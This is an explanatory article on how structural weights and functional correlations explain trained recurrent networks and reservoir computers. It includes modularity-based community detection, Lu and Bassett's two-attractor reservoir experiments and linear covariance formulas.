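# Functional connectivity and structural weights as explanations of trained recurrent networks

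## What are structural and functional connectivity in a recurrent network?

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network whose units feed back on one another, so its state at each step depends on its previous state as well as the current input. This feedback gives the network a memory of recent inputs, which makes it suitable for signals that change over time. Neuroscientists also train recurrent networks on laboratory tasks and study the results as models of brain circuits. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its output is right, but this does not show how the network produces that output.

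Structural connectivity and functional connectivity are two common ways to describe the trained network. Structural connectivity is the matrix of connection weights, which specifies how strongly each unit acts on each other unit. Functional connectivity is a matrix of statistical similarities, which measures how closely the activity of each pair of units varies together while the network runs. Units with no connection between them can behave almost identically, and the pattern of similarity can change from one task to the next while every weight stays the same. This raises the question of whether the similarities explain something about what a network has learned that the weights do not. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as "the weights" and what counts as an explanation.

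### The network and what training changes

A simple recurrent network follows the update equation

x(t+1) = tanh(W x(t) + W_in s(t) + c)

Here x(t) is a list of N numbers, the activity of the N units at step t, and s(t) is the input at that step. To get its next value, each unit adds up the current activity of the units that connect to it, weighted by the entries in its row of W. It then adds its share of the input, weighted by W_in, and a constant from c, called the bias. The function tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. A separate matrix, the read-out, turns activity into output:

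y(t) = W_out x(t)

Many studies use a similar equation in which activity changes gradually. Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024), in *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, used networks of 100 recurrent units that obey τ dx/dt = −x + f(W x + W_in s + c), where τ sets the speed of change and f is a squashing function. Simulating this equation in steps of length τ, with tanh as f, gives the first equation.

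In a fully trained network, training can change the recurrent weights W, the input weights W_in, the biases c and the read-out weights W_out. This is usually done by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then adjusts every weight to reduce it. In a reservoir computer, the recurrent weights are random and stay fixed, as do the input weights and biases, and training changes only the read-out weights.

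The proportions are worth seeing in an actual case. Lu and Bassett (2018), in *Invertible generalized synchronization*, built a reservoir of 2,000 units in which 2% of the possible recurrent connections exist, or about 80,000 weights. Each unit listens to one of three input channels, and the read-out produces three numbers. Training therefore adjusts 6,000 read-out weights and leaves some 84,000 other numbers at their random starting values. The training rule is short:

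W_out(t+1) = W_out(t) + α [s(t) − y(t)] x(t)ᵀ

Each read-out weight changes in proportion to the output error times the activity of the unit it reads from, and α sets the step size. The target here is the input signal itself, so the reservoir learns to reproduce its input.

Once the output matches, Lu and Bassett disconnect the external signal and feed the output back in its place. Substituting y(t) for s(t) in the update equation gives

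x(t+1) = tanh((W + W_in W_out) x(t) + c)

The matrix in the inner brackets is the closed-loop matrix. Training changes this matrix, and so changes the loop that generates the learned behaviour, even though W stays fixed. While the external signal is driving the reservoir, however, W_out does not appear in the update equation, so training the read-out does not change the states that the reservoir visits under a given signal, as Lu and Bassett note.

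### Two matrices from one network

Unless stated otherwise, structural connectivity here means the recurrent weight matrix W, where W_ij is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i. It excludes the input weights and the read-out. This omission is often harmless for a fully trained network, but it matters for a reservoir computer, where only the read-out is trained.

Functional connectivity takes more steps, because someone has to run the network first. The analyst chooses an input, lets the network run, records x(t) over some window of time and computes the Pearson correlation for each pair of units:

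F_ij = Σ_t (x_i(t) − x̄_i)(x_j(t) − x̄_j) / √[ Σ_t (x_i(t) − x̄_i)² × Σ_t (x_j(t) − x̄_j)² ]

where x̄_i is the average activity of unit i over the window. The result is 1 if two units move in perfect proportion, −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises, and near 0 if neither tells you anything about the other by way of a straight line. Subtracting the means and dividing by the size of the fluctuations removes any difference in overall level or amplitude, so a quiet unit and a loud one can correlate perfectly.

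| | Structural connectivity (W) | Functional connectivity (F) |
|---|---|---|
| Comes from | the network's parameters | a recording of its activity |
| Direction | directed: W_ij and W_ji can differ | symmetric: F_ij equals F_ji |
| Values | any real number | −1 to 1 |
| Zero entries | often the great majority | usually very few |
| After training | fixed | varies with the input and the time window |

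Two units can have strong functional connectivity without any structural connectivity between them. Suppose the structural connectivity W and the biases are zero, so the units do not interact, and each unit receives its own input channel with the same input weight. If both channels carry the same signal, the functional connectivity between the units is 1. If the second channel carries the first with its sign reversed, it is −1, and if the channels are unrelated, it is about 0. Functional connectivity also depends on the time window. If the channels agree for the first half of a recording and oppose each other for the second, the functional connectivity is 1 in the first half and −1 in the second. Over the whole recording it is about 0, provided the signal fluctuates around zero with the same strength throughout.

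Correlation is also symmetric, so it doesn't show the direction of influence. A correlation of 0.8 between two units can arise when the first drives the second, the second drives the first, each drives the other, or a third unit or an input drives both.

The terms come from brain imaging, which measures wiring and activity separately. *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework* (Zamani Esfahlani, Jo and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers infer structural connectivity between brain regions from diffusion MRI, which traces bundles of white-matter fibres. They usually compute functional connectivity as the correlation between two regions' signals in functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. The wiring changes over years of development and ageing, whereas the correlations fluctuate within short periods. Both kinds of network contain communities, but structural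 communities tend to be compact groups of neighbouring regions, while functional ones spread across the whole brain.

Functional connectivity was never meant to measure influence, for which neuroscientists have a third notion, effective connectivity. *Time domain measures of inter-channel EEG correlations* quotes Karl Friston and colleagues, who define functional connectivity as "temporal correlations between spatially remote neurophysiological events" and effective connectivity as the influence that one neural system exerts on another, directly or indirectly.

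In *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023), Ostojic and Fusi point out that trained model networks are fully observable, whereas experiments on real brains typically give no access to the connectivity underlying the activity. Neuroscientists may well study correlations because they can't measure the synaptic weights, but someone with a trained network can read every weight exactly and needs another reason to compute correlations.

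### From a correlation matrix to communities

One reason is that a correlation matrix is easy to summarize. A network of 2,000 units has 1,999,000 distinct pairs, too many to read, so researchers look for communities (many papers say "modules"), which are groups of units more strongly linked to each other than a null model predicts. The null model describes the links expected if there were no groups. A partition assigns every unit to exactly one community. The most popular way to choose a partition is to score each one by its modularity, written Q, and look for the highest score.

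It might seem enough to minimise the links that run between groups. Newman (2006), in *Finding community structure in networks using the eigenvectors of matrices*, explains why it is not: the minimum is always zero, and one reaches it by putting everything into a single group. A good partition has fewer links between groups than chance would give, or equivalently more links within them. Newman's definition is accordingly the number of links inside communities minus the number one would expect there. For links with weights, Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, write it as

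Q = (1/2m) Σ_ij [ A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m ] δ(g_i, g_j)

A_ij is the weight of the link between units i and j, here their correlation. The strength k_i is the sum of all link weights at unit i, and 2m is the sum of all the strengths. g_i is the community label of unit i, and δ equals 1 when two labels match and 0 otherwise, so only pairs in the same community count.

The term k_i k_j / 2m comes from a null model in which every link is cut in half and the loose ends are joined at random, so that each unit keeps its total strength but its partners are random. A loose end meets unit j with probability k_j / 2m, and unit i has k_i worth of loose ends, so the expected weight between the two units is k_i k_j / 2m. A link between two units that each have many strong links must therefore be especially strong to count in favour of grouping them. Q lies between −1 and 1, and it is 0 when all units share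 one community.

For example, four units a, b, c and d might have a correlation of 0.8 between a and b and between c and d, and 0.1 between every other pair. Each unit's correlation with itself is 1 by definition and therefore uninformative, so we set the diagonal of the correlation matrix to zero. Every unit then has strength 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1, the strengths add up to 2m = 4, and the expected weight for any pair is 1 × 1 / 4 = 0.25.

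For the partition into {a, b} and {c, d}, the sum runs over ordered pairs, so the link between a and b counts twice and contributes 1.6. These pairs include each unit with itself, so the expected weight has four terms of 0.25, which total 1. The community {a, b} contributes 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, and {c, d} contributes the same. Dividing the total of 1.2 by 4 gives Q = 0.3.

*A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) gives an equivalent form that serves as a check. For each community, it takes the fraction of all link weight inside the community and subtracts the square of the fraction of link ends attached to it. Here that is 0.4 − 0.5² = 0.15 for each pair, and 0.3 in total.

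Other partitions of the same four units score lower. Four communities of one unit each score −0.25, and the mismatched pairs {a, c} and {b, d} score −0.4. Keeping a and b together but separating c from d gives 0.025. Four units have only 15 possible partitions, so one can check them all and confirm that 0.3 is the maximum.

An exhaustive search is infeasible with 2,000 units. Finding the true maximum is NP-hard, a class of problems for which no efficient general method is known, so researchers use heuristics. Blondel and colleagues proposed the best known of these in 2008, and it was later named after their university town, Louvain.

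1. Put every unit in a community of its own.
2. Take one unit, and compute how Q would change if that unit left its community and joined the community of each of its neighbours. Move it to wherever the gain is largest, or leave it in place if no move gives a gain.
3. Do the same for every other unit, and keep going round until a complete round produces no move.
4. Build a smaller network in which each community becomes a single node. The link between two nodes is the sum of the links between their members, and links within a community become a link from the node to itself.
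5. Repeat from step 1 on the smaller network, and stop when nothing improves.

On the four units, the procedure starts at Q = −0.25. Moving a into b's community would raise Q by 0.275, whereas moving it into c's or d's would lower Q by 0.075, so a joins b. No move of b would raise Q, so b stays. Moving c into {a, b} would lower Q by 0.15, whereas moving it into d's community would raise Q by 0.275, so c joins d. Q is now 0.3, and another round moves no units. The procedure then shrinks the network to two nodes. Merging these would lower Q to 0, so the procedure stops.

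In this toy case the heuristic finds the best partition. In general it finds a partition that no single move can improve, and the result can depend on the order in which it visits the units. In a retrospective, Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023) add that any method that maximises modularity inherits its weaknesses, including a tendency to report communities even in random graphs.

Unlike ordinary link weights, correlations can be negative, so a unit with one correlation of 0.8 and another of −0.8 would have a strength of zero, as if it had no links. Zamani Esfahlani and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to split the matrix into positive and negative parts, work out a null model for each, and subtract the negative score from the positive. Positive correlations within a community raise the combined score, and negative ones lower it. Tanner and colleagues use a variant of this method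 and report that it tends to group units whose activity rises together and separate units whose activity moves in opposite directions.

The procedure also works with links other than correlations, and versions exist for directed networks, so it can be used to look for communities in W. When a paper says that a network "is modular", readers may need to check which matrix was partitioned. Lu and Bassett partitioned the correlations and found that the communities in one reservoir differed between two tasks.

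### What would count as an explanation

The weights explain a network's behaviour in the sense that, given W, W_in, W_out, c, a starting state and the input, we can compute every later state, and from those the correlations. But 90,000 numbers that reproduce the behaviour are another copy of the network, and won't satisfy someone who wanted the network explained. Lu and Bassett look to functional connectivity for a related reason. W is the same in every task their reservoir has learned, so the pattern in W cannot explain how it learned several. They suggest that the correlations may have "explanatory content", but whether they do depends on what we require of an explanation.

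The least demanding kind of explanation is a description of the network's organisation that is much shorter than the full record but preserves most of its content. Grouping units into communities can provide a good description of this kind. Tanner and colleagues replaced each unit's activity with the average activity of its community and compared the result with the original recording. The average correlation was 0.71 for a network trained to judge which of two noisy signals was larger on average, and 0.69 for one trained to respond to one cue and withhold its response to another.

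A good description of a network's activity may not describe what the network learned, though. A driven reservoir has the same correlation matrix before and after training, for the reason given above, and so the same communities. Disconnecting the signal after training may not reveal a difference either. With an ideal read-out, the states that the reservoir passed through under the external signal also satisfy the closed-loop equation, so a reservoir that reproduces its signal well should show much the same correlations as the untrained reservoir did when driven by that signal. Training adds the ability to sustain this activity without the signal. Attributing communities to learning therefore requires a comparison with the untrained network under the same input.

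A more demanding standard is whether the partition predicts what the network will no longer be able to do when we lesion it by setting chosen units or connections to zero. Correlations alone don't guarantee this. For example, a unit might receive input and follow the task perfectly, but have outgoing weights that are all zero, both in W and in the read-out. It may correlate strongly with every unit that matters, and the algorithm will place it in their community, yet deleting it changes nothing. Tanner and colleagues therefore cut the read-out connections of one community at a time to test whether the network was using the information its communities carried. The fair comparison is a lesion of the same number of units chosen without regard to the partition, because removing any large part of a network is likely to do some damage.

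Another kind of explanation is a mechanism, the steps by which weights and inputs produce the behaviour. Lu and Bassett propose one for their reservoir. Under a steady drive, the reservoir's activity x stops depending on its starting state and comes to depend only on the current state s of the system that generates the signal, so x = ψ(s) for some function ψ. If the reservoir has many more units than the signal has dimensions, ψ is likely to be invertible, meaning that different values of s produce different activity. The read-out then learns an approximation to the inverse of ψ, and the feedback loop lets the reservoir supply its own input. The proposal requires that two copies of the reservoir converge when they start from slightly different states and receive the same signal, which can be tested. Across 640 random networks, Lu and Bassett found that the output error was especially large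 where this condition failed.

That account does not include communities in W or F. It explains how a random W can be good enough and why a single read-out can serve several signals, as long as the activity they evoke does not overlap. To add functional communities to such a mechanism, someone would have to show how the weights and inputs make the activity of units in a group vary together, and how the read-out or the feedback loop then uses that shared variation.

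## How did one set of weights show different communities in two tasks?

Lu and Bassett trained a reservoir of 2,000 units to imitate two chaotic systems, then grouped the units into communities by the similarity of their activity in each task. The communities differed between the two tasks, although every weight in the network was the same in both. The preprint dates from 2018, and a journal version appeared in *Chaos* in 2020.

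### The two tasks

The reservoir learned the Lorenz and Rössler systems, two standard examples of chaos. Each has three variables, X, Y and Z, and three equations for their rates of change:

Lorenz: dX/dt = 10(Y − X), dY/dt = X(28 − Z) − Y, dZ/dt = XY − 8Z/3

Rössler: dX/dt = −5(Y + Z), dY/dt = 5X + 2.5Y, dZ/dt = 10 + 5Z(X − 4)

Neither system repeats exactly, and a tiny change in the starting state soon leads to a completely different path. But each system's paths all settle onto one bounded set of states, called its attractor. The Lorenz attractor has two lobes, and the state circles one for a while before crossing to the other. On the Rössler attractor, the state spirals outwards in a nearly flat disc, then rises out of the disc and drops back towards the centre. To imitate either system, the reservoir has to generate new paths on the right attractor, because replaying a recording would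 reproduce only one path.

Lu and Bassett chose coefficients that make the two systems run at similar speeds. They rescaled each variable to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and sampled it every 0.02 time units to get 50,000 data points per training run. Then they added 10 to all three Lorenz variables and subtracted 10 from all three Rössler variables to separate the reservoir's responses to the two signals.

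Each unit in the reservoir receives recurrent connections from about 40 others, with weights as likely to be negative as positive. The weight matrix W has a spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue) of 1.4, so if tanh did not limit the activity, repeated multiplication by W would eventually make it grow by a factor of 1.4 at each step. The biases lie between −1 and 1, and the input weights between −0.05 and 0.05. Each unit receives only one of X, Y and Z.

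Training alternated between the two signals over 1,000 repetitions. In each run, Lu and Bassett let the activity settle for 5,000 steps, then adjusted the read-out during the remaining 45,000. After 200 repetitions, they cut the runs into shorter pieces so that the read-out would converge on weights that suit both tasks.

### Why one read-out can serve both tasks

The method relies on generalised synchronisation, in which the reservoir's activity is a function of the current state of the system that produces the signal, x(t) = ψ(s(t)). The activity has 2,000 values and the signal has three, so the activity isn't a copy of the signal, but the reservoir returns to the same state whenever the signal does. *Learn to Synchronize, Synchronize to Learn* (2020) analyses the role of this effect in training reservoir computers more generally.

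The test is whether two copies of the reservoir converge under the same signal. If δ(t) is the difference between their states at step t, the largest conditional Lyapunov exponent measures how fast that difference grows or shrinks:

λ = lim (T→∞) (1/T) log( |δ(T)| / |δ(0)| )

When λ is negative, the copies converge. At each step the difference changes according to δ(t+1) = J(t) δ(t), where J is the Jacobian, the matrix saying how a small change in each unit now alters every unit at the next step. For this reservoir its entries are

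J_ij(t) = (1 − x_i(t+1)²) W_ij

The factor in brackets is the slope of tanh. It is 1 for a unit whose activity is 0 and falls towards 0 as the activity approaches 1 or −1. This is why a reservoir with a spectral radius of 1.4 can still become independent of its starting state. For example, if every unit had an activity of 0.6 or −0.6, every factor would be 0.64. The largest eigenvalue of J would then be about 0.9 in magnitude, and small differences would eventually disappear.

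With two signals, the reservoir's activity traces out two shapes in its 2,000-dimensional state space, one for each attractor. A single read-out has to turn points on the first shape into Lorenz values and points on the second into Rössler values. If the shapes overlapped, the read-out would have to produce two different outputs from the same activity. Lu and Bassett therefore state that learning both attractors requires a negative exponent and shapes that do not overlap. The offsets of 10 and −10 help prevent overlap.

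### Switching without changing a weight

Once the trained reservoir runs on its own output, its state alone determines which system it imitates, because nothing in its equation specifies one. In one of Lu and Bassett's runs, the reservoir started from a random state and moved onto the Lorenz attractor. A short burst of Rössler signal switched it to the Rössler attractor, where it stayed long after the burst ended. A short burst of Lorenz signal then switched it back.

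The cue works because of generalised synchronisation. While the external signal is present, the reservoir's activity converges on ψ(s) whatever its starting state, so a brief Rössler signal brings the reservoir into the region of state space it occupied during Rössler training. When the feedback resumes, the reservoir continues from there. The closed-loop matrix, which includes the trained read-out, is the same for both tasks.

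Another reservoir learned four attractors in this way: one periodic, one quasi-periodic (a mixture of rhythms that never quite realign) and two chaotic. The method needs each attractor to be stable in the trained reservoir. When one was unstable, Lu and Bassett saw the output leave it and move to the other attractor without a cue.

### Comparing the communities

In Lu and Bassett's example network, modularity maximisation produced three communities in the Lorenz task and two in the Rössler task. Each partition covers all 2,000 units, so these are two ways of dividing the same network, not separate groups of units that are each active in only one task.

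Lu and Bassett then built and trained 100 networks with different random weights. In each one, they took the communities from one task and compared the average correlation between units in the same community with the average between units in different communities. They made this comparison using the correlations from both tasks and again using the recurrent weights.

| | Grouped by Lorenz communities | Grouped by Rössler communities |
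|---|---|---|
| Correlations in the Lorenz task | higher within communities | not significantly higher within |
| Correlations in the Rössler task | not significantly higher within | higher within communities |
| Recurrent weights | higher within communities | higher within communities |

Correlations are expected to be higher within communities in the task that defined them, because the algorithm looks for groups with high internal correlations and would find some in almost any correlation matrix. The comparisons across tasks are the informative ones. If the same units had moved together in both tasks, the Lorenz communities would also have had higher internal correlations in the Rössler task. Across 100 networks, their internal correlations in that task were not significantly higher.

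Part of the mismatch could come from the search for communities, which can return different partitions of very similar matrices. To check this, one could split a long Lorenz recording in half, find the communities in the first half and test them on the second. If they fit the second half but not the Rössler task, the change of task is responsible.

### The weights inside the communities

The last row of the table suggests that the communities are not entirely independent of the weights. Lu and Bassett suspected that the communities might have some structural basis, because even a random network has denser and sparser patches by chance. They found that, in the same random matrix, the average recurrent weight was significantly higher within communities than between them for both the Lorenz and Rössler communities.

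The weights and the communities should be somewhat related. A positive weight from one unit to another tends to make the second follow the first, which raises their correlation, while a negative weight tends to lower it. An algorithm that groups units by correlation will therefore put pairs with positive weights in the same community slightly more often than chance.

The relation could also be very weak and still reach statistical significance. Each network has about 80,000 recurrent weights, so the average weight differs little from one random network to the next. By a rough calculation, a comparison over 100 networks could detect a difference in average weight of less than a thousandth of the weights' range, which would be useless for predicting which units belong to the same community.

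Lu and Bassett say this result leaves open whether some weight matrices support a greater variety of functional communities than others. They also ask whether one can predict from a matrix how many community structures it can produce, and so how many systems it can learn. In other simulations, they tested what kind of wiring makes learning easier. They began with a ring in which each unit connects only to its 40 nearest neighbours, then replaced a growing share of these connections with random ones. The reservoirs learned both tasks consistently and performed best when the wiring was most random. Learning evidently did not require communities in W, though these tests did not examine the functional communities.

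In an appendix, Lu and Bassett compare the weights inside the Rössler communities with those inside the Lorenz communities. They use t-tests, which divide the difference between two averages by its uncertainty. Values beyond about 2 in either direction count as significant. Connections were stronger inside the Rössler communities. For the first and second communities, t was −11.6 and −10.1 for positive connections, and −12.0 and −10.6 for negative ones. Global efficiency, which is high when short paths link the units, was also higher in the Rössler communities (t between −6.3 and −9.9). The clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of a unit are also connected, did not differ significantly (t = −0.39 and 0.04).

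They conclude that the communities in the two tasks have different structural support. But community size alone could explain the results. In the example network, the two Rössler communities average 1,000 units and the three Lorenz communities average 667. With 2% of possible connections present, a unit has about 20 incoming connections from within a community of 1,000 and about 13 from within one of 667. If "strength" means the total weight of a unit's connections inside its community, as it usually does in network analysis, it will be greater in the larger community even if the weights have no structure. Paths will also tend to be shorter there, because each unit has more connections. The clustering coefficient will be about the same, because in a random network it depends on the fraction of connections present, which is 2% in both.

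If most of the 100 networks resembled the example, differences in community size alone would produce these results. Comparing each community with randomly chosen groups of the same size would test this.

Lu and Bassett also see the appendix as support for the view that all the units take part in both tasks, with the tasks occupying different regions of the state space, rather than separate subnetworks learning the two attractors. This is plausible, but the communities are poor evidence for it, because modularity maximisation assigns every unit to a community whether or not the unit contributes anything. The design of the reservoir is better evidence, since the input reaches every unit in both tasks and the read-out can draw on all 2,000. Finding out whether the reservoir needs them all would require lesioning some of them.

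### Would an untrained reservoir show the same communities?

Lu and Bassett point out that the reservoir's internal representation of an attractor depends only on generalised synchronisation and is "not affected by updating" the read-out. A driven reservoir therefore has the same communities before and after training, so the difference in communities between tasks doesn't mean that learning produced them.

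The theory therefore implies that an untrained reservoir should show the same communities as the trained reservoir, and that these should differ between the two signals, even though the untrained reservoir could not imitate either system. Lu and Bassett do not report an experiment that tests this.

The deduction is exact if the correlations come from activity recorded while an external signal drives the reservoir. Lu and Bassett do not specify whether they recorded the activity this way or while the trained reservoir ran on its own output. If it ran on its own output, the deduction should still hold approximately. The reservoir's path will differ from the one it took under the signal, because the system is chaotic, but correlations over a long recording depend only on how often each combination of activities occurs.

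If the reservoir was running on its own, the two tasks had the same weights and no external input, so the difference in communities must have come from the reservoir's state. Training would then have made both patterns of activity self-sustaining, but the patterns would already have been present in the untrained reservoir's responses to the two signals.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Critical-like behavior in reservoir computing*, did measure self-sustained activity. They trained some reservoirs of 2,000 units on either the Rössler or the Lorenz attractor and others on both, then let them run on their own output. They grouped units whose correlations exceeded a high threshold, rather than maximising modularity, and counted the groups of each size across 500 reservoirs. The frequency of groups of size s approximately followed a power law, falling as s^−1.3 for the Rössler attractor and as s^−1.9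 for the Lorenz attractor. In reservoirs trained on both, the distribution depended on which attractor they were reproducing, and it closely matched the distribution in reservoirs trained on that attractor alone.

This agreement fits the deduction. Learning a second attractor changes the read-out, but it did not noticeably change the sizes of the groups for the first. However, Wang and Wang compared only the sizes of the groups, not which units were in them. They also used a window of 1,000 steps and a threshold of 0.95 for Rössler, but 150 steps and 0.98 for Lorenz. A shorter window is reasonable for Lorenz because that system oscillates much faster in their study, but the different settings may account for some of the difference between the exponents.

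Wang and Wang also compared a reservoir that learned the Rössler attractor with one that failed to, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of training. The two reservoirs had clearly different distributions of group sizes, which seems to conflict with their other result. However, Wang and Wang produced the failure by changing the reservoir itself, giving it a quarter as many connections, a tenth of the input strength and a slower response. The failed reservoir was also running on its own faulty output, so its activity did not follow the Rössler system.

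It is uncertain whether the journal version includes the community analysis. Lu and Bassett's 2020 abstract lists four phenomena: learning several systems, switching between them, filling in missing variables and separating mixed signals. It does not mention communities, but neither does the preprint's abstract. In *Multi-functional reservoir computing*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2024) cite the work by its 2020 date and say it found a different functional network and community structure for each attractor, which suggests that the journal version includes the analysis.

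### The offsets and the signals

If the communities do not come from training, they must come from the way a fixed reservoir responds to two different signals. The signals differ in their dynamics and in the offsets that Lu and Bassett added. An offset does not directly affect correlations, because the formula subtracts each unit's average activity, but it can affect them indirectly by changing how strongly each unit responds to its inputs.

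Suppose unit i has an input weight w_i and a bias c_i. The offset adds 10w_i to the unit's total input in the Lorenz task and subtracts the same amount in the Rössler task. So although the two tasks share the same weights, the unit's effective bias is c_i + 10w_i in the Lorenz task and c_i − 10w_i in the Rössler task.

The change in offset is large compared with the signal's fluctuations. For a unit with an input weight of 0.05, the offset contributes 0.5 in the Lorenz task and −0.5 in the Rössler task, while the fluctuations typically contribute about 0.05. If the unit has a bias of 0.5, its total input, excluding the recurrent connections, is centred on 1 in the Lorenz task and on 0 in the Rössler task. The slope of tanh is 0.42 at 1 and 1 at 0, so a small change in input changes the unit's output more than twice as much in the Rössler task. Because these slopes multiply the weights in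 the Jacobian, the units influence one another differently in the two tasks even though W is the same.

This effect requires the random biases. Tanh is symmetric about the origin, so without biases the two offsets would put the units at mirror-image levels of activity, where the slopes are equal.

Later experiments also gave each attractor its own constant input. Du and colleagues added a label channel, which feeds each attractor's fixed number to every unit through random weights. After training, the label alone is enough to retrieve the attractor. They report that each attractor has a stable and unique functional network in the reservoir. Performance was best when the labels and the separation between the signals both took intermediate values. They explain this as a balance between the stability, complexity and distinguishability of the functional networks. Wang and Wang used labels of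 0.1 and 0.2, along with offsets of 0.5 and −0.5.

One could separate the effect of the offsets from that of the dynamics, without any training, by driving a single reservoir with each signal at each offset and comparing the four correlation matrices. If the Lorenz signal produces the same communities at 10 and at −10, the offset is unimportant. If the communities change with the offset, they depend partly on a choice made in preparing the data.

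Even without offsets, the two signals would tend to group the units differently, as follows from their equations. In the Lorenz system, dX/dt = 10(Y − X). The variance of X neither grows nor shrinks over a long recording, so the covariance of X and Y must equal the variance of X. The correlation between X and Y is therefore the standard deviation of X divided by that of Y, which is about 0.9. In the Rössler system, dY/dt = 5X + 2.5Y, and the same reasoning applied to Y gives a covariance of minus half the variance of Y. The correlation is therefore negative, and close to −0.5 if the two variables fluctuate by similar amounts.

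If one unit receives X and another receives Y, both through positive input weights, the Lorenz signal tends to push them in the same direction, while the Rössler signal tends to push them in opposite directions. Grouping units by correlation would therefore tend to put these two in the same community in the Lorenz task and in different communities in the Rössler task, without any contribution from W or from training. The recurrent connections complicate this, because each unit also receives the activity of about 40 others. Lu and Bassett compared the communities only with the recurrent weights. The input weights are also fixed, and comparing the communities with them too would show how far the groups reflect which variable each unit receives.

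## How do weights and inputs produce correlations between units?

Two units become correlated when the same fluctuations reach both, either directly or through other units. These fluctuations may start outside or inside the network. The input determines which fluctuations travel along the paths set by the weights, so one set of weights can produce many patterns of correlation. A short formula expresses this relationship exactly for a linear network, in which each unit adds up what it receives. Including the effect of the squashing function then shows what can change between tasks in a network like Lu and Bassett's reservoir.

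### The covariance of a linear network

Suppose the input changes slowly enough for the activity to settle at every moment. Without tanh, the settled state satisfies

x = W x + e

Here e_i is the external input to unit i plus any noise. (The biases are constant, so in a linear network they shift the averages without changing the covariances.) Moving W x to the left-hand side gives (I − W) x = e, where I is the identity matrix, so x = (I − W)⁻¹ e. Each unit's activity is a fixed weighted sum of the entries of e.

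Now let e fluctuate, and let S be its covariance matrix, so that S_ij is the average product of the deviations of e_i and e_j from their means. The covariance matrix of the activity is then

C = (I − W)⁻¹ S (I − W)⁻ᵀ

where the last factor is the transpose of the first. Dividing each entry by the two units' standard deviations turns covariance into functional connectivity: F_ij = C_ij / √(C_ii C_jj). The weights do not fix the correlations unless S is fixed too.

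*How Structure Determines Correlations in Neuronal Networks* (Pernice, Staude and colleagues, 2011) applies a formula of this kind to a model of neurons that fire at random, where each spike briefly raises or lowers the firing rates of the neurons it reaches. The noise in this model is the randomness of the spikes. *Effects of Firing Variability on Network Structures with Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity* gives the full formula, where S is a diagonal matrix of the neurons' average firing rates.

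The inverse matrix hides the routes, but one can expand it as a series:

(I − W)⁻¹ = I + W + W² + W³ + …

The entry of W² for units i and j is Σ_k W_ik W_kj, which adds up every two-step route from j through some unit k to i. Likewise, W³ adds up the three-step routes, and so on. Substituting the series into the formula for C gives

C = S + W S + S Wᵀ + W S Wᵀ + W² S + S (Wᵀ)² + …

If the sources are independent, S is diagonal and each term is easy to interpret. W S and S Wᵀ represent the direct connections between units i and j, one for each direction. W S Wᵀ represents shared input, because its entry for i and j is Σ_k W_ik S_kk W_jk, which is large when some unit k sends strong connections to both. W² S and its transpose represent chains with one unit in between. In general, a source's fluctuations can reach i and j along routes of different lengths, and each pair of routes, one to i and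 one to j, contributes the product of its weights times the source's variance.

*Network inference via process motifs for lagged correlation in linear stochastic processes* (2022) also describes the contributions as pairs of walks that start at a common node and end at i and j. Either walk can have length zero, in which case i or j is itself the common node. This quantifies Reichenbach's principle that when two things correlate, one influences the other or something else influences both, which *Motifs for processes on networks* (2020) cites as the common-cause principle.

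Each contribution is a product of weights, so a route through an odd number of negative weights reverses the sign of the fluctuation, and routes can cancel each other. In random networks where inhibition outweighs excitation, Pernice and colleagues found that pairs of routes with an odd total length lowered the average covariance and pairs with an even total length raised it, so the contributions at each length partly cancelled those at the length before. They also placed neurons on a ring and connected them mainly to their neighbours. With the overall density of connections held constant, this left the average covariance unchanged but could make the individual values vary far more widely. This variation matters for communities because a partition needs some pairs to correlate more than others.

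Longer routes also make direct connections harder to identify from covariances. In the study's sparse random networks, the distribution of covariances had two peaks. In denser networks the peaks merged because so many indirect routes linked each pair. Another network contained excitatory hubs, neurons with unusually many outgoing connections. Connecting the hubs mostly to each other raised the average covariance, even though the average contributions of direct connections and simple shared input stayed the same. The increase came entirely from longer routes, which can't be detected by examining the weights one pair at a time.

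The formula depends on the assumption that the input changes slowly. If e instead takes a new, independent value at every step, its fluctuations reach unit i after one delay and unit j after another, and they coincide only when the delays are equal. The covariance between units at the same step is then

C = S + W S Wᵀ + W² S (Wᵀ)² + …

and a direct connection on its own contributes nothing, since the receiving unit always follows one step late. (Adding up the covariances at all time lags recovers the full formula, and this total is what Pernice and colleagues analysed.) Correlations at a single moment, which is how most studies compute functional connectivity, therefore favour shared input over direct influence when the input is fast.

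Both series converge only if the spectral radius of W, the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues, is below 1. When it is close to 1, contributions shrink slowly with route length, so very long routes matter. When it exceeds 1, fluctuations in a stepwise linear network grow without limit. *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes this instability under strong weights as a limitation of linear theories. The formula therefore cannot be applied directly to Lu and Bassett's weights, which have a spectral radius of 1.4.

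### Small examples

Take three units, with no connection between units 1 and 2. Unit 3 sends each of them a connection of weight 1, and each of the three has its own independent noise of variance 1. The only non-zero weights are W_13 and W_23. No route is longer than one step, so W² is zero and the formula reduces to

C = I + W + Wᵀ + W Wᵀ

Units 1 and 2 each have variance 2, half from their own noise and half from unit 3. Their covariance is 1, all of it from the shared-input term W Wᵀ. Their correlation is 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5, although neither unit affects the other. If one of the two weights changes from 1 to −1, the covariance changes sign and the correlation becomes −0.5.

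The correlation between units 1 and 2 also depends on how much unit 3 fluctuates. If unit 3 has variance v, the correlation is v/(v + 1). It is 0.2 in a task where unit 3 varies little (v = 0.25) and 0.9 in a task where it varies widely (v = 9).

Saturation can have a similar effect. Suppose a task adds a constant input to unit 1 that pushes it onto the flat part of tanh, where its response to unit 3 falls to a tenth of what it was. (The slope of tanh is 0.1 at a total input of about 1.8.) If the noise is added after tanh, unit 1 is now 0.1 times unit 3 plus noise, with a variance of 1.01. Its covariance with unit 2 is 0.1, so their correlation falls to 0.1/√(1.01 × 2), or about 0.07, even though the weights haven't changed.

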